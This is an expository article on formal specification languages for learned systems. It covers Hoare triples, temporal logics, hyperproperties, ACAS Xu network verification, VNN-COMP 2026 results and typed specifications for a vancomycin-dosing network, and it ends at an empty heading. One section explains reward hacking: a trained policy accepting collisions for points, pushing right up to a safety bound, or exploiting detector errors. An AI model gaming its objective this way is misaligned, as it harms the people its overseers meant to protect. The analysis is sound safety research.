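# Specification languages for bounding learned and optimising systems

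## What a specification says about a learned system

A specification language is a formal notation for stating what a system may and may not do, precisely enough for a machine to check. A statement in such a language is called a specification. Computer scientists devised the first specification languages in the 1960s and 1970s for programs written by hand, and they now apply them to systems that learn their behaviour through training. A learned system runs on a policy, which is a rule, often a neural network, that maps what the system observes to an action or to probabilities over actions. An optimiser produces the policy by searching for whatever scores highest on some objective.

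Engineers want a robot to behave "as desired", a phrase that *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes as "fraught with ambiguity". To remove the ambiguity, the paper first chooses a formal model of the system, then expresses requirements as statements about that model. A toy model is enough to show the parts.

### A delivery robot with five states

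Suppose a robot carries medicine from a hospital pharmacy to a ward along one corridor. At each step it either moves forward or waits.

| State | Facts true there | If the robot goes | If the robot waits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pharmacy | none | empty corridor 0.8, occupied corridor 0.2 | pharmacy 1 |
| Empty corridor | none | ward 1 | empty corridor 1 |
| Occupied corridor | person_near | ward 0.9, collision 0.1 | empty corridor 0.5, occupied corridor 0.5 |
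| Ward | delivered | trip over | trip over |
| Collision | person_near, contact | trip over | trip over |

This table is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) also includes a reward for each state and action in its definition.

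An MDP alone doesn't determine how often the robot collides, because the robot's choices are open until a policy fixes them. A hasty policy always goes, while a cautious policy waits if the corridor is occupied and goes otherwise. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, also allow policies that choose at random, such as one that flips a coin when the corridor is occupied and goes on heads. Once a policy π has fixed every choice, or the odds of every choice, only chance remains, and the result is the induced Markov chain. In this chain, the probability of moving from state s to state s′ is the sum, over the actions a, of π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a).

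For the coin-flipping robot in an occupied corridor, that sum gives 0.45 for the ward, 0.05 for a collision, and 0.25 each for an empty and a still-occupied corridor. If x is the chance of an eventual collision from an occupied corridor, then x = 0.05 + 0.25x, because an empty corridor is harmless and a still-occupied one puts the robot back where it was. This gives x = 1/15. The robot meets an occupied corridor on one trip in five, so its chance of a collision over the whole trip is 1/75, or about 1.3 per cent. The hasty robot collides on 0.2 × 0.1 = 2 per cent of trips, and the cautious one never does.

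One run of the chain is a sequence of states, for instance pharmacy, occupied corridor, occupied corridor, empty corridor, ward. Most specifications refer to states only through atomic predicates, which are basic yes-or-no facts such as person_near. A labelling function maps each state to the set of predicates true in it (the second column of the table), so the run above becomes { }, {person_near}, {person_near}, { }, {delivered}. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) calls this sequence of labels the trace and the sequence of states the path. Other authors use "trace" for the sequence of states.

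The labels carry less information than the states. The pharmacy and the empty corridor both have the empty label, so no formula over these three predicates can distinguish a robot stuck in the pharmacy from one stuck in the corridor. No predicate describes a scraped wall or a spilled medicine, so no formula can forbid either.

### The Hoare triple

There is an older way to state requirements, which deals with a piece of code and needs no model of states over time. In 1969 Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced a notation that ties together a precondition, a program and a postcondition. The usual form today is {P} C {Q} (Hoare put the brackets round the program instead). Read aloud, it is: if P is true when C starts, then Q is true when C finishes. For the robot, C might be the function that turns a distance reading d, in metres, into a speed v:

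{0 ≤ d ≤ 1} v := speed(d) {v = 0}

The triple means that the function returns a speed of zero whenever the reading is a metre or less. It means the same if the function is a neural network, though someone then has to prove it for every reading between 0 and 1 metre.

The triple doesn't limit what the function returns for inputs outside the precondition, so at d = 1.01 it may return any speed. The triple also doesn't guarantee that C finishes. Hoare's example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, with the postcondition that x = r + y × q and the remainder r is smaller than y. For 7 divided by 2, r runs through 7, 5, 3, 1 while the quotient q counts up to 3, which gives 7 = 1 + 2 × 3. But if y = 0, the subtraction never makes r smaller and the loop runs forever. The triple still holds, because no run finishes with a wrong answer. Hoare therefore called the condition he proved "necessary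 (but not sufficient)" for correctness.

The division by zero is a case of vacuous satisfaction, which means meeting a specification in a way that makes it empty. An impossible precondition also causes vacuous satisfaction. If P requires d to be both below 0 and above 1, every program satisfies the triple.

### Bounds, objectives, and two kinds of property

A Hoare triple is a bound that forbids some behaviour, whereas an objective is a quantity to maximise and ranks behaviour without forbidding any. Yang and colleagues define an objective as a function that assigns a number to each run, and the value of a policy as the average of that number over the runs of its induced chain. Suppose the robot earns 100 points for a delivery and loses 10 for every step. The hasty policy delivers 98 per cent of the time in two steps and averages 98 − 20 = 78 points. The cautious policy always delivers but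 takes 2.4 steps on average, so it averages 100 − 24 = 76.

A temporal formula can serve as an objective or as a constraint. Yang and colleagues use it as an objective by giving a run 1 if it satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise, so a policy's value is its probability of satisfying the formula. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) keeps the formula separate from the reward and calls a policy feasible if the chain it induces satisfies the formula. The two uses give different results when the formula is hard to satisfy. If the best available policy satisfies it 70 per cent of the time, maximising the probability returns that policy, but requiring at least 95 per cent rules out every policy.

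Bounds on runs over time come in two basic kinds, safety and liveness, which Alpern and Schneider (1985) defined exactly in *Defining Liveness*. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it does so at some identifiable point, after which no continuation can repair the damage. "The robot never touches a person" is a safety property, since the run has failed as soon as contact becomes true. A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning of a run still has some continuation that satisfies it. "The robot eventually delivers" is a liveness property: a robot that has waited a thousand steps could still deliver on the next one. (The definition ranges over all sequences of states, including ones this robot couldn't produce, so the dead end after a collision doesn't spoil the example.)

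An observer can therefore catch a safety violation when it happens, but can never refute a liveness property by watching for a finite time. Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. For example, "delivers within 20 steps" is a safety property because a run has failed for good once step 20 passes without a delivery.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Hoare's triple for the division program covers a safety property, that the program never ends with a wrong answer, but leaves out termination, which is a liveness property. Practical requirements usually mix the two. The office robot in the survey by Manganaris and colleagues has to keep returning to two offices, reach the break room at some point, and stay out of the conference room while people are using it. If the conference room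 rule were the only requirement, a robot that never left its starting room would satisfy it.

### One call, one run, many runs

Requirements also differ in what a checker has to look at. A Hoare triple applies to a single function call, with its input and output. "Never touches a person" applies to a single run, and a system meets the requirement if every one of its runs does. "Collides on fewer than one trip in a hundred" applies to a probability distribution over runs, so a single trip can't show whether the system meets it. The hospital may also not want onlookers to infer from the robot's route which drug it is carrying. To check that, one has to compare runs with different drugs.

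A requirement of this last sort is a hyperproperty. It relates several runs to one another, so it can't be checked from one run alone. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a hyperproperty as a set of sets of traces, whereas an ordinary property is a set of traces. The definition also covers some averages, such as a one-second limit on the mean response time over all runs, which the paper contrasts with the same limit on the mean in each run. Suppose a system has 100 runs with equally many requests, 99 of them averaging 0.5 seconds and one averaging 20. The overall mean is 0.695 seconds, so the system meets the limit over all runs, but one run exceeds the per-run limit.

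Clarkson and Schneider also show that narrowing a system's choices can break a hyperproperty, though it never breaks a property of single runs. Their example is a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, so its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. Restricting the system to always output the secret bit adds no new runs, but the output now reveals the secret. Training also narrows choices, since it selects one policy from all those the MDP allows. A proof made before training that the robot's possible routes are independent of the drug may therefore no longer hold afterwards.

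Finkbeiner also counts robustness as a hyperproperty, meaning the guarantee that a small disturbance won't move a system far from its expected behaviour. So the common requirement that a vision network treat two nearly identical images alike is a hyperproperty, not a requirement on a single call.

Five families of specification language cover most of this ground:

- Preconditions and postconditions, the P and Q of the Hoare triple, apply to one call.
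- Refinement types apply to one call too, but build the condition into the data type (the real numbers between 0 and 1, say), so that a type checker can enforce it wherever such a value appears.
- Linear temporal logic (LTL) applies to one run, as a sequence of labels, and can state what must hold always, eventually, next or until something else.
- Signal temporal logic (STL) applies to one run of real-valued signals, such as a distance, over intervals of time, and gives a margin as well as a verdict.
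- Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) applies to the distribution over runs, and bounds the probability that a run satisfies a temporal condition.

None of the five can express comparisons between runs in its standard form, but extensions can. HyperLTL adds the quantifiers "for all traces" and "there is a trace" to LTL, relational Hoare logic supports reasoning about combinations of programs, and *HyperPCTL* (2018) adds similar quantifiers to PCTL for requirements that relate the probabilities of independent runs.

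### Randomness and missing predicates

All of these languages have two difficulties with learned systems, one of which is randomness. Many policies choose at random, and their environment is random too, so a requirement on every run can't distinguish rare failures from frequent ones. The coin-flipping robot fails "never touches a person" because some of its runs end in contact, and it would still fail if contact happened once in a billion trips. A bound on the probability separates these cases, but somebody has to supply the probabilities in the model, and the result is only as accurate as they are. If driving through an occupied corridor leads to a collision with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1, the hasty robot's collision rate is 4 per cent instead of 2.

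The other problem is that real inputs don't come labelled with the predicates a specification uses. In the table, person_near is an entry in a column, but a real robot has a camera. A greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, can take 256^4096 values, a number almost ten thousand digits long, and none of those images includes a value for person_near. Similarly, no variable in a paragraph of text records whether the paragraph reveals a patient's diagnosis.

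Most of the research assumes that this problem does not arise. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) notes that much of the literature treats the predicates as observable, either perfectly or with some noise. *PlatoLTL* (2026) acknowledges that it too assumes a true labelling function, like most work that trains policies on LTL formulas. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) call this assumption a key limitation. They study reward machines, which are finite-state machines that give reward as events occur, and point out that a learner with faulty event detection learns the wrong machine. To address this, they keep a probability for each event instead of a yes or no.

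Errors in the labels can hide violations. *Time to Reason* (2026) gives the example of a factory rule, "do not package until inspection has been completed", and a vision module that misreads some of the images, so that a sequence which breaks the rule counts as compliant. The same can happen with the robot. If it follows the cautious policy with a detector that misses a person one time in ten, independently at each step, then in an occupied corridor it goes with probability 0.1. A calculation like the earlier one gives a collision on one trip in 275. A checker that reads the detector's output will still report no violations, because it will find no step at which the robot moved while person_near was true.

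### Specifications under search

A programmer who writes the robot's controller by hand uses a lot of knowledge that the specification omits, such as that the robot shouldn't hit a patient to save time. An optimiser works from the score alone. On the scoring above, it returns the hasty policy, by 78 points to 76, because a collision carries no penalty beyond the lost delivery. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy earns its reward in a way the designers didn't intend, and Manganaris and colleagues mention it among the reasons for not relying on reward functions alone.

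Adding a bound helps, but the search then goes right up to the bound. Suppose the chance of a collision is capped at 1 per cent per trip, and the robot drives through an occupied corridor with probability q. Its chance of a collision is 0.04q/(1 + q), and its average score rises steadily with q, from 76 points at q = 0 to 78 at q = 1. The best permitted choice is q = 1/3, where the robot averages 77 points and collides on exactly 1 per cent of trips. The hospital may have meant the cap as a worst case that would almost never arise, but optimisation makes it the normal rate. A careful programmer given the same cap might well have written the cautious controller, which stays far below it.

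A system can satisfy a conditional requirement by never meeting its condition. For example, "If the robot enters the corridor, it delivers within five steps" is vacuously true of a robot that stays in the pharmacy. If the score penalises late deliveries heavily enough but doesn't penalise failing to deliver, staying in the pharmacy is also the best policy.

A bound proved for the trained policy holds however hard the optimiser searched, provided that the model's probabilities and labels are right. But training can favour policies that benefit from errors in what the proof assumes. A hand-written controller will run into the detector's mistakes by accident, at roughly the rate they occur. If training penalises movement only when the detector reports a person, however, a policy scores better where the detector fails than where it works, and training can steer it towards those places.

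## Preconditions and postconditions for an aircraft collision-avoidance network

The standard test case for preconditions and postconditions on neural networks comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises its own aircraft (the ownship) how to turn when another aircraft (the intruder) comes near. Its designers modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, computed the best advisory for each situation and stored them in a lookup table. The table needs more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified avionics hardware, so researchers trained neural networks that take up less than 3 megabytes to imitate it. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested their verifier on an early prototype of these networks, and other researchers have used the same prototype ever since.

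The system has seven inputs. Two of them, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, select which of 45 networks to run, each with 300 hidden neurons. The selected network takes the other five inputs and returns a score for each possible advisory: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

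### A property with its constants

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. The third is roughly that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. The exact precondition P puts limits on all five inputs:

| Input | Meaning | Condition in P |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ρ | distance to the intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| θ | direction of the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading | −0.06 to 0.06 radians |
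| ψ | intruder's heading relative to the ownship's | at least 3.10 radians |
| v_own | speed of the ownship | at least 980 feet per second |
| v_int | speed of the intruder | at least 960 feet per second |

At ψ = π, or about 3.14, the two aircraft fly in exactly opposite directions. The postcondition Q is that the score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest of the five. The property is that for every input satisfying P, the output satisfies Q. Reluplex proved it for all 42 networks the property covers, in just under eight hours altogether. Q leaves the choice of turn open, so a network could advise weak left at one point and strong right at the next and still satisfy the property.

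A violated property can mean a mistake in the specification rather than a fault in the network, and the verifier's output looks the same in both cases. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower than the ownship. Of the 36 networks tested, 35 violated it. The networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, and on reflection this was acceptable behaviour, so the specification was wrong. Property 8 also failed, but its counterexample exposed a real discrepancy between the network and the lookup table.

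### How a verifier splits cases

Each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z), a function known as a ReLU. A ReLU is either active, in which case it passes z on unchanged, or inactive, in which case it outputs zero. A network with one input x and two hidden neurons is enough to show what this means for a proof:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂

The network computes the absolute value of x. Suppose the claim is that for every x between −1 and 2, the output y is at most 2.

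A quick first attempt takes the range of x and computes the range of each neuron separately. This gives h₁ between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 3. The bound on y is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because it includes the case where both neurons reach their maximum together, which can't happen for any single x.

The verifier therefore splits on the state of a neuron. If x ≥ 0, then h₁ = x and h₂ = 0, so y = x, which is at most 2. If x ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ = −x, so y = −x, which is at most 1. These two cases cover every possible x, so the claim holds.

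If the postcondition is instead y ≤ 1.5, the verifier looks for an input that satisfies the precondition but gives y > 1.5. No input with x ≤ 0 does this. When x ≥ 0, the output equals x, so x = 1.8 is a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network on it.

If each of 300 neurons can be active or inactive, there are 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Reluplex delays splitting neurons into active and inactive cases for as long as it can. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities, by letting neurons temporarily hold inconsistent values during the search.

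Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on the same two-neuron network, asking whether some x between 0 and 1 gives an output of at least 0.5. Reluplex starts with every value at zero and raises y to 0.5. The sum then forces h₁ to 0.5, but that neuron's input is still zero, so Reluplex raises the input to 0.5 as well. This forces x to 0.5, and all the constraints now hold without any splits. Reluplex splits on a neuron only after repairing it five times in this way. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about a tenth of the neurons often determined the state of all the others.

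### Local robustness

Many properties of image classifiers have the same form. A network is δ-locally robust at an input x if it gives the same label to every x′ that differs from x by at most δ in each coordinate. The precondition P is that x′ lies in this box around x, and the postcondition Q is that x′ gets the same label as x.

The previous section counted robustness among the hyperproperties, which compare several runs. Local robustness doesn't require this comparison because x is fixed in advance, so its label is a constant and the verifier only has to consider one call to the network. Global robustness requires similar outputs for every pair of nearby inputs, so the verifier has to reason about two copies of the network at once. Katz and colleagues managed this only for small networks.

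"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" reports tests of local robustness at five input points of one ACAS Xu network. At the first point, Reluplex found an input within δ = 0.05 that changed the advisory, but proved that there is none within δ = 0.025. At the fifth point, it proved robustness even for δ = 0.1. That proof took about four hours, compared with six seconds for δ = 0.01.

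Robustness doesn't require the label to be right. A network that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust but useless, so optimising for robustness favours less discriminating networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results that show some of this loss in classifiers trained to be provably robust on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. When one architecture was trained for changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range, it classified 83.54 per cent of test images correctly, and a verifier could prove robustness for 66.04 per cent. When it was trained for changes of up to 8/255, these figures fell to 57.19 and 35.49 per cent.

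### Verifiers in 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which the organisers run all the verifiers on the same problems. ACAS Xu is still one of its benchmarks, with 186 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit, which is now 116 seconds. In 2017, by comparison, Reluplex spent more than four and a half days on property 1 and still ran out of time on four of the 45 networks.

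The winning tool in the main track of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of 3,373 instances (about 94 per cent), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Like the other leading tools, it uses a graphics processor to compute bounds on each layer, which are tighter than those in the first attempt above, and splits cases when the bounds don't suffice. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry that searches for counterexamples and computes bounds but never splits cases, solved 1,551. Vibecheck, which came second, solved 3,108. Its developers had the AI coding tool Claude Code write it over two months. The networks in the competition range from a few hundred parameters to 138 million, while an ACAS Xu network has about 13,000.

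A result reported as "proved" may be wrong. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no comparable check for a claimed proof. If every tool wrongly reports that a property holds, the error goes unnoticed. One benchmark, SoundnessBench, therefore contains counterexamples planted so that ordinary searches miss them. Ladner and colleagues list 94 incorrect or unsupported results for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN. One long-term goal they name is for tools to output proofs that others can check.

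Rounding causes another gap. Many verification algorithms model networks using exact real numbers, but computers run them in finite precision, so a counterexample very close to the boundary can appear on one machine and not on another. The 2026 rules specify a reference implementation, which makes the results reproducible but doesn't establish which answer is right for the network on board an aircraft.

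The competition states its properties in a format called VNN-LIB. A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample (P and not Q), so a tool proves the property by showing that no input fits the description. Version 1.0 couldn't express properties that involve several calls or several networks. It also lacked functions such as sine and cosine, so the designers of a power-grid benchmark built the physics of the grid into the network. Roy, Antony and Gimelli (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, add that version 1.0 had no precise syntax or semantics and depended on a network format whose meaning is informal and keeps changing. They give version 2.0 a formal syntax, a type system, a semantics and support for several networks in one specification, and they formalise the whole standard in the theorem prover Agda. Every benchmark in the 2026 main track came with a 2.0 version, though tools used 1.0 where they didn't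 support a 2.0 construct.

### What a claim about one call omits

The proof of Property 3 is correct but gives little assurance about collisions. Under P, the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at roughly 1,940 feet per second or more, so they pass each other in less than a second. In that time the strongest turn moves the ownship about 22 feet sideways. The usual definition of a near mid-air collision is a horizontal distance below 500 feet with no vertical separation. Two aircraft at the same altitude will therefore have a near mid-air collision whatever the network advises.

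Whether the system avoids collisions depends on the closed loop, in which the network issues an advisory, the aircraft moves, and the network runs again on the new situation. Bak and Tran set out to prove this loop safe in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022). They made the system's task easy by assuming perfect sensors, instant obedience to each advisory, and an intruder flying straight at constant speed.

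Their method works backwards from the collisions. They also change the system slightly, by rounding positions, speeds and headings to a grid before each call, so that they can run the network on each grid point and never have to reason about its neurons. The steps are:

1. Divide all near-collision states into pieces. The first grid had steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, which gave 1,267,200 pieces.
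2. For each piece, compute exactly which states lead to it after one second under a given advisory.
3. Keep only those states in which the network, run on the rounded values, would issue that advisory.
4. Repeat from step 2. If no earlier states remain, the system can't reach that piece. If the trail leads back to an intruder more than 60,760 feet away, where an encounter begins, the rounded system is unsafe.
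5. Replay any unsafe encounter on the original network without rounding. If no collision occurs there, refine the grid and start again.

The search usually found collisions in less than a minute, and these were real collisions in the original system. In one, a fast intruder comes into range and the network immediately commands a turn, but the ownship is too slow to get clear. In another, the ownship is already moving out of the intruder's path when the network turns it back in. Bak and Tran proved safety for ownship speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, but only for the version with rounding. They found a collision in the original system at 964.1 feet per second, just below that range.

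Random testing would probably have missed the more extreme cases. Bak and Tran simulated encounters in batches of 1.5 million and found about 17 collisions per batch, or one in 88,000 encounters, when both aircraft stayed at the same altitude. When the vertical separation was shrinking, most batches contained none. None of the 150 million simulations at equal altitude produced a collision with the ownship flying faster than 452.3 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 881.6.

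The ten properties couldn't have revealed these collisions, because they constrain only the network's five inputs and five scores, not how the aircraft move. A turn back into the intruder's path is a mistake only because of where it takes the aircraft over the following seconds. Checking local robustness could also miss this kind of failure. In a 159-second encounter, the advisory flips from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's direction θ wraps from −π to π. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump causes the collision. The two values describe the same direction, directly behind the ownship, but they lie at opposite ends of the input range. A small box around one doesn't contain the other, so a network could be provably robust at both and still give opposite advice.

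Bak and Tran also criticise the usual way of evaluating such systems, which compares the number of near collisions in simulation with and without the system. An optimiser that minimises this total will allow a new collision in one encounter if doing so prevents two elsewhere. The turn back into the intruder's path shows that a system can cause collisions.

Preconditions and postconditions can cover a whole encounter, but only if the step they describe includes the physics. The proof needs a set S of states that contains every starting state and no collisions, and from which one advisory and one second of flight always lead to another state in S. The claim {state in S} one step {state in S} then rules out collisions after any number of steps. The VNN-COMP benchmark cersyve consists of similar claims. It uses an additional network, trained to mark out the safe set, and merges it with the controller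 and the physics into a single network for the verifier. Its systems have only two to six state variables. No such set exists for the ACAS Xu prototype over the full range of speeds, because the collisions Bak and Tran found start from permitted states.

### When the input is an image

The five inputs of an ACAS Xu network are physical quantities, so the precondition P is easy to write. For "slow down when a stop sign is in view", the postcondition is easy, but nobody can write the precondition as a formula over pixels, because it would have to cover every position, shape and orientation that a stop sign can have in an image. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that anyone who had such a formula could use it as the detector and wouldn't need machine learning. Local robustness avoids this problem by starting from images that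 people have already labelled, so it covers only small variations on known stop signs.

Xie and colleagues propose to use a second network as the predicate. Let f be the network that drives the car and g a network trained only to recognise stop signs. The property becomes:

{true} y₁ := f(x), y₂ := g(x) {if y₂ = yes, then y₁ = decelerate}

A verifier can treat f and g as one larger network and split cases as before. Xie and colleagues built a prototype by extending the verifier Marabou without substantially changing its core.

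A proof of this property means that f brakes for every sign that g detects, but f may still miss every sign that g misses. Relying on the proof therefore means trusting g and whoever trained and tested it. If g always answers "no", the property is vacuous. Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data from f, and preferably with a different architecture, so that the two don't share systematic errors. They also suggest that regulators could supply reference networks. But if an optimiser trains f only to satisfy the property, nothing in that training makes f brake for a sign that g misses, however independent g was at the start.

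The experiments were small. One property required f to label an image c whenever g recognised class c. In the traffic-sign tests of this property, f had 36 hidden neurons, g had 15, and the images were 16 by 16 pixels. The verifier proved the property for all of these networks, which Xie and colleagues attributed to the low resolution. For handwritten digits, every check that finished found a counterexample, though the networks had not been trained to satisfy the property.

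When a property covers all possible images, many of its counterexamples look nothing like real photographs. To exclude them, Xie and colleagues add an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, and apply the property only to images that it reproduces well. An autoencoder tends to do badly on images unlike its training data. Part of the specification again depends on a network, so the guarantee does not cover any real image that the autoencoder reproduces badly.

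Text needs a similar step. The safeNLP benchmark at VNN-COMP concerns, among other things, whether a classifier recognises when a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. Its designers generate rewordings of each question, use a language model to turn them into points in a 30-dimensional space, and draw the smallest box that contains these points. The precondition P is that the input lies in the box, and the postcondition Q is that the classifier labels it correctly. The proof covers every point in the box, including points that correspond to no sentence, but a rewording that the designers did not generate may fall outside the box.

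### Conditions taken from older programs

When a neural network replaces a program that people already trusted, the older program can supply the specification. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues, 2024) does this for networks that choose the quality of streamed video and those that control how fast a computer sends data. Its method, SpecTRA, needs only records of what several older algorithms did, not their source code.

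Suppose a video player can fetch the next few seconds in low, medium or high quality. With two seconds of video in reserve, one older algorithm chose low and another chose medium. With three seconds, both chose low. Neither chose high, so SpecTRA could produce the condition {reserve between 2 and 3 seconds} choose {low or medium}. SpecTRA ignores inputs for which the older algorithms together chose every option, because it can't rule any option out. It groups the remaining records into boxes that cover enough of them with as little total volume as possible. A larger box includes more inputs with no record, and the condition applies to those as well.

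Chaudhary and colleagues describe the results as guidance, not strict requirements, partly because engineers adopt the networks to outperform the older algorithms. A strict postcondition would forbid some of that improvement and turn any flaw shared by all the older algorithms into a requirement. The approach also needs an older program. For ACAS Xu, that program is the lookup table, and the counterexample to property 8 was an input on which the network and the table disagreed. Katz and colleagues expected retraining to remove the disagreement, but even a network that agreed with the table everywhere would only be as safe as the table.

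## Refinement types for a drug-dosing network

A refinement type adds a logical condition to a data type. For example, {x : ℝ | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1} is the type of real numbers between 0 and 1. Before a program runs, a type checker tests whether each value the program uses has the type required there. If a function takes a number between 0 and 1, the checker accepts a number known to lie between 0 and 0.5, but rejects an arbitrary real number unless the program first tests that it is in range.

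In a function type, the condition on the output can mention the input. Suppose a function chooses a dose d for a patient whose blood already contains a concentration c of the drug. Each unit of dose raises the concentration by at most 0.0415, and the concentration must never exceed 30. The function's type is then:

(c : {c : ℝ | 0 ≤ c ≤ 30}) → {d : ℝ | d ≥ 0 and c + 0.0415d ≤ 30}

At c = 20 this allows any dose up to about 241, and at c = 30 it allows only zero. A Hoare triple expresses the same requirement:

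{0 ≤ c ≤ 30} d := dose(c) {d ≥ 0 and c + 0.0415d ≤ 30}

Robustness can also be expressed as a refinement of a network's input and output types, as Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) describe in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*.

The type is part of the function's declaration, so the checker applies it at every call. If a programmer passes a raw sensor reading to the dosing function, the checker rejects the program unless the program handles readings above 30. If the dose goes to a pump that accepts values from 0 to 800, the checker can verify that every dose is within range, since c is at least 0 and d is therefore at most 723.

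The dosing type is also a dependent type, meaning a type that mentions a value (here c). Dependent types can record the size of a tensor, which is an array of numbers. If a network's input has type Tensor Real [5], the type checker rejects both a call with four measurements and an attempt to read a sixth.

Vehicle and CAISAR are languages for writing typed specifications of neural networks. Vehicle has dependent types for tensor sizes, but leaves numerical conditions like the one on d to an external verifier, because an ordinary type checker can't practically prove them for thousands of trained weights. CAISAR builds on WhyML, a language for program verification. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, it connects to many more verifiers than Vehicle and can use several together, but it has no dependent types, so it can't put the input size in the type.

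### A limit on the dose

Vancomycin is an antibiotic for severe infections. Too much can damage the kidneys, and too little may not cure the infection. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) used Vehicle to specify and verify a network that chooses a dose every 12 hours. Its five inputs are the drug concentration, body temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The network has hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons and about 9,000 parameters.

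The specification covers adults aged 18 to 89 who weigh 50 to 100 kilograms, with a temperature of 36.5 to 40 °C and 7,500 to 20,000 white cells per microlitre. The concentration must start between zero and a limit called C_safe, and the safety requirement is that it never exceeds that limit.

To connect doses with concentrations, Sirman and colleagues treat the body as a single container. A dose D, taken by mouth, produces this concentration after time t:

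C(D, t) = D · ka / (Vd · (ka − ke)) · (e^(−ke·t) − e^(−ka·t))

Here ka is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug, ke is the rate at which the body eliminates it, and Vd is the volume through which the drug spreads. The concentration rises until t = ln(ka/ke) / (ka − ke) and then falls.

*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) presents the same case with the example constants ka = 4.5, ke = 3.5, Vd = 10 and C_safe = 30, given without units. The peak then comes at t = 0.251, when the two exponentials are about 0.4149 and 0.3227. Multiplying their difference, 0.0922, by 4.5/10 gives a peak of 0.0415D, the figure in the type above.

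The formula contains exponentials, but once the constants are fixed, the peak is a constant multiple of the dose. The condition on the network is therefore linear, which suits the verifier Marabou. Vehicle can't represent the exponentials exactly, so the user supplies upper and lower bounds for them, and Rocq checks these bounds. Rocq is a proof assistant, a program in which people write mathematical proofs and have each step checked. Using the bounds instead of the exact values lowers the largest permitted dose at c = 20 only slightly, from 241.0 to 240.8.

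### Clinical units and scaled inputs

Neural networks usually learn better when their inputs have similar sizes, so Sirman and colleagues subtract the mean of the training data from each measurement and divide by the standard deviation before passing the result to the network. If the training temperatures had a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 0.8 °C, the network would receive 36.5 °C as −1.875 and 40 °C as 2.5.

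The specification makes normalisation explicit by calling the trained network pk and defining normpk(x) = pk(normalise(x)), so clinicians can read the conditions on normpk in ordinary units. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) uses "embedding gap" to mean the lack of a practical way to connect proofs about scaled numbers with proofs about physical quantities. Without that connection, engineers usually write the requirement three times, for training, for the verifier and for the proof assistant, and judge informally whether the versions agree.

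Their own example is a car in a crosswind. The car measures its distance from the centre of the road. The network receives the current reading b and the previous reading a, and returns a change of velocity u. For readings between −3.25 and 3.25 metres, the specification requires u + 2b − a to lie between −1.25 and 1.25.

Scaling maps the range from −4 to 4 metres onto 0 to 1, so 3.25 metres becomes (3.25 + 4)/8 = 0.90625. Substituting b = 8x₀ − 4 and a = 8x₁ − 4 turns the upper limit into u + 16x₀ − 8x₁ < 5.25. The condition is the same, but its connection to the road is hard to see. Vehicle does this algebra automatically, and if the verifier finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back into metres.

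Vehicle's types don't prevent every mistake with units. The vancomycin specification declares one type for clinical inputs and another for scaled inputs, but both are just names for Tensor Real [5]. The predicate that lists the clinical ranges declares its argument as the scaled type, and the checker accepts it. If someone left out the call to normalise, the program would still pass the type checker. Marabou would then test the network on a scaled temperature of 36.5, or 36.5 standard deviations above the mean.

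### Training, verification and proof

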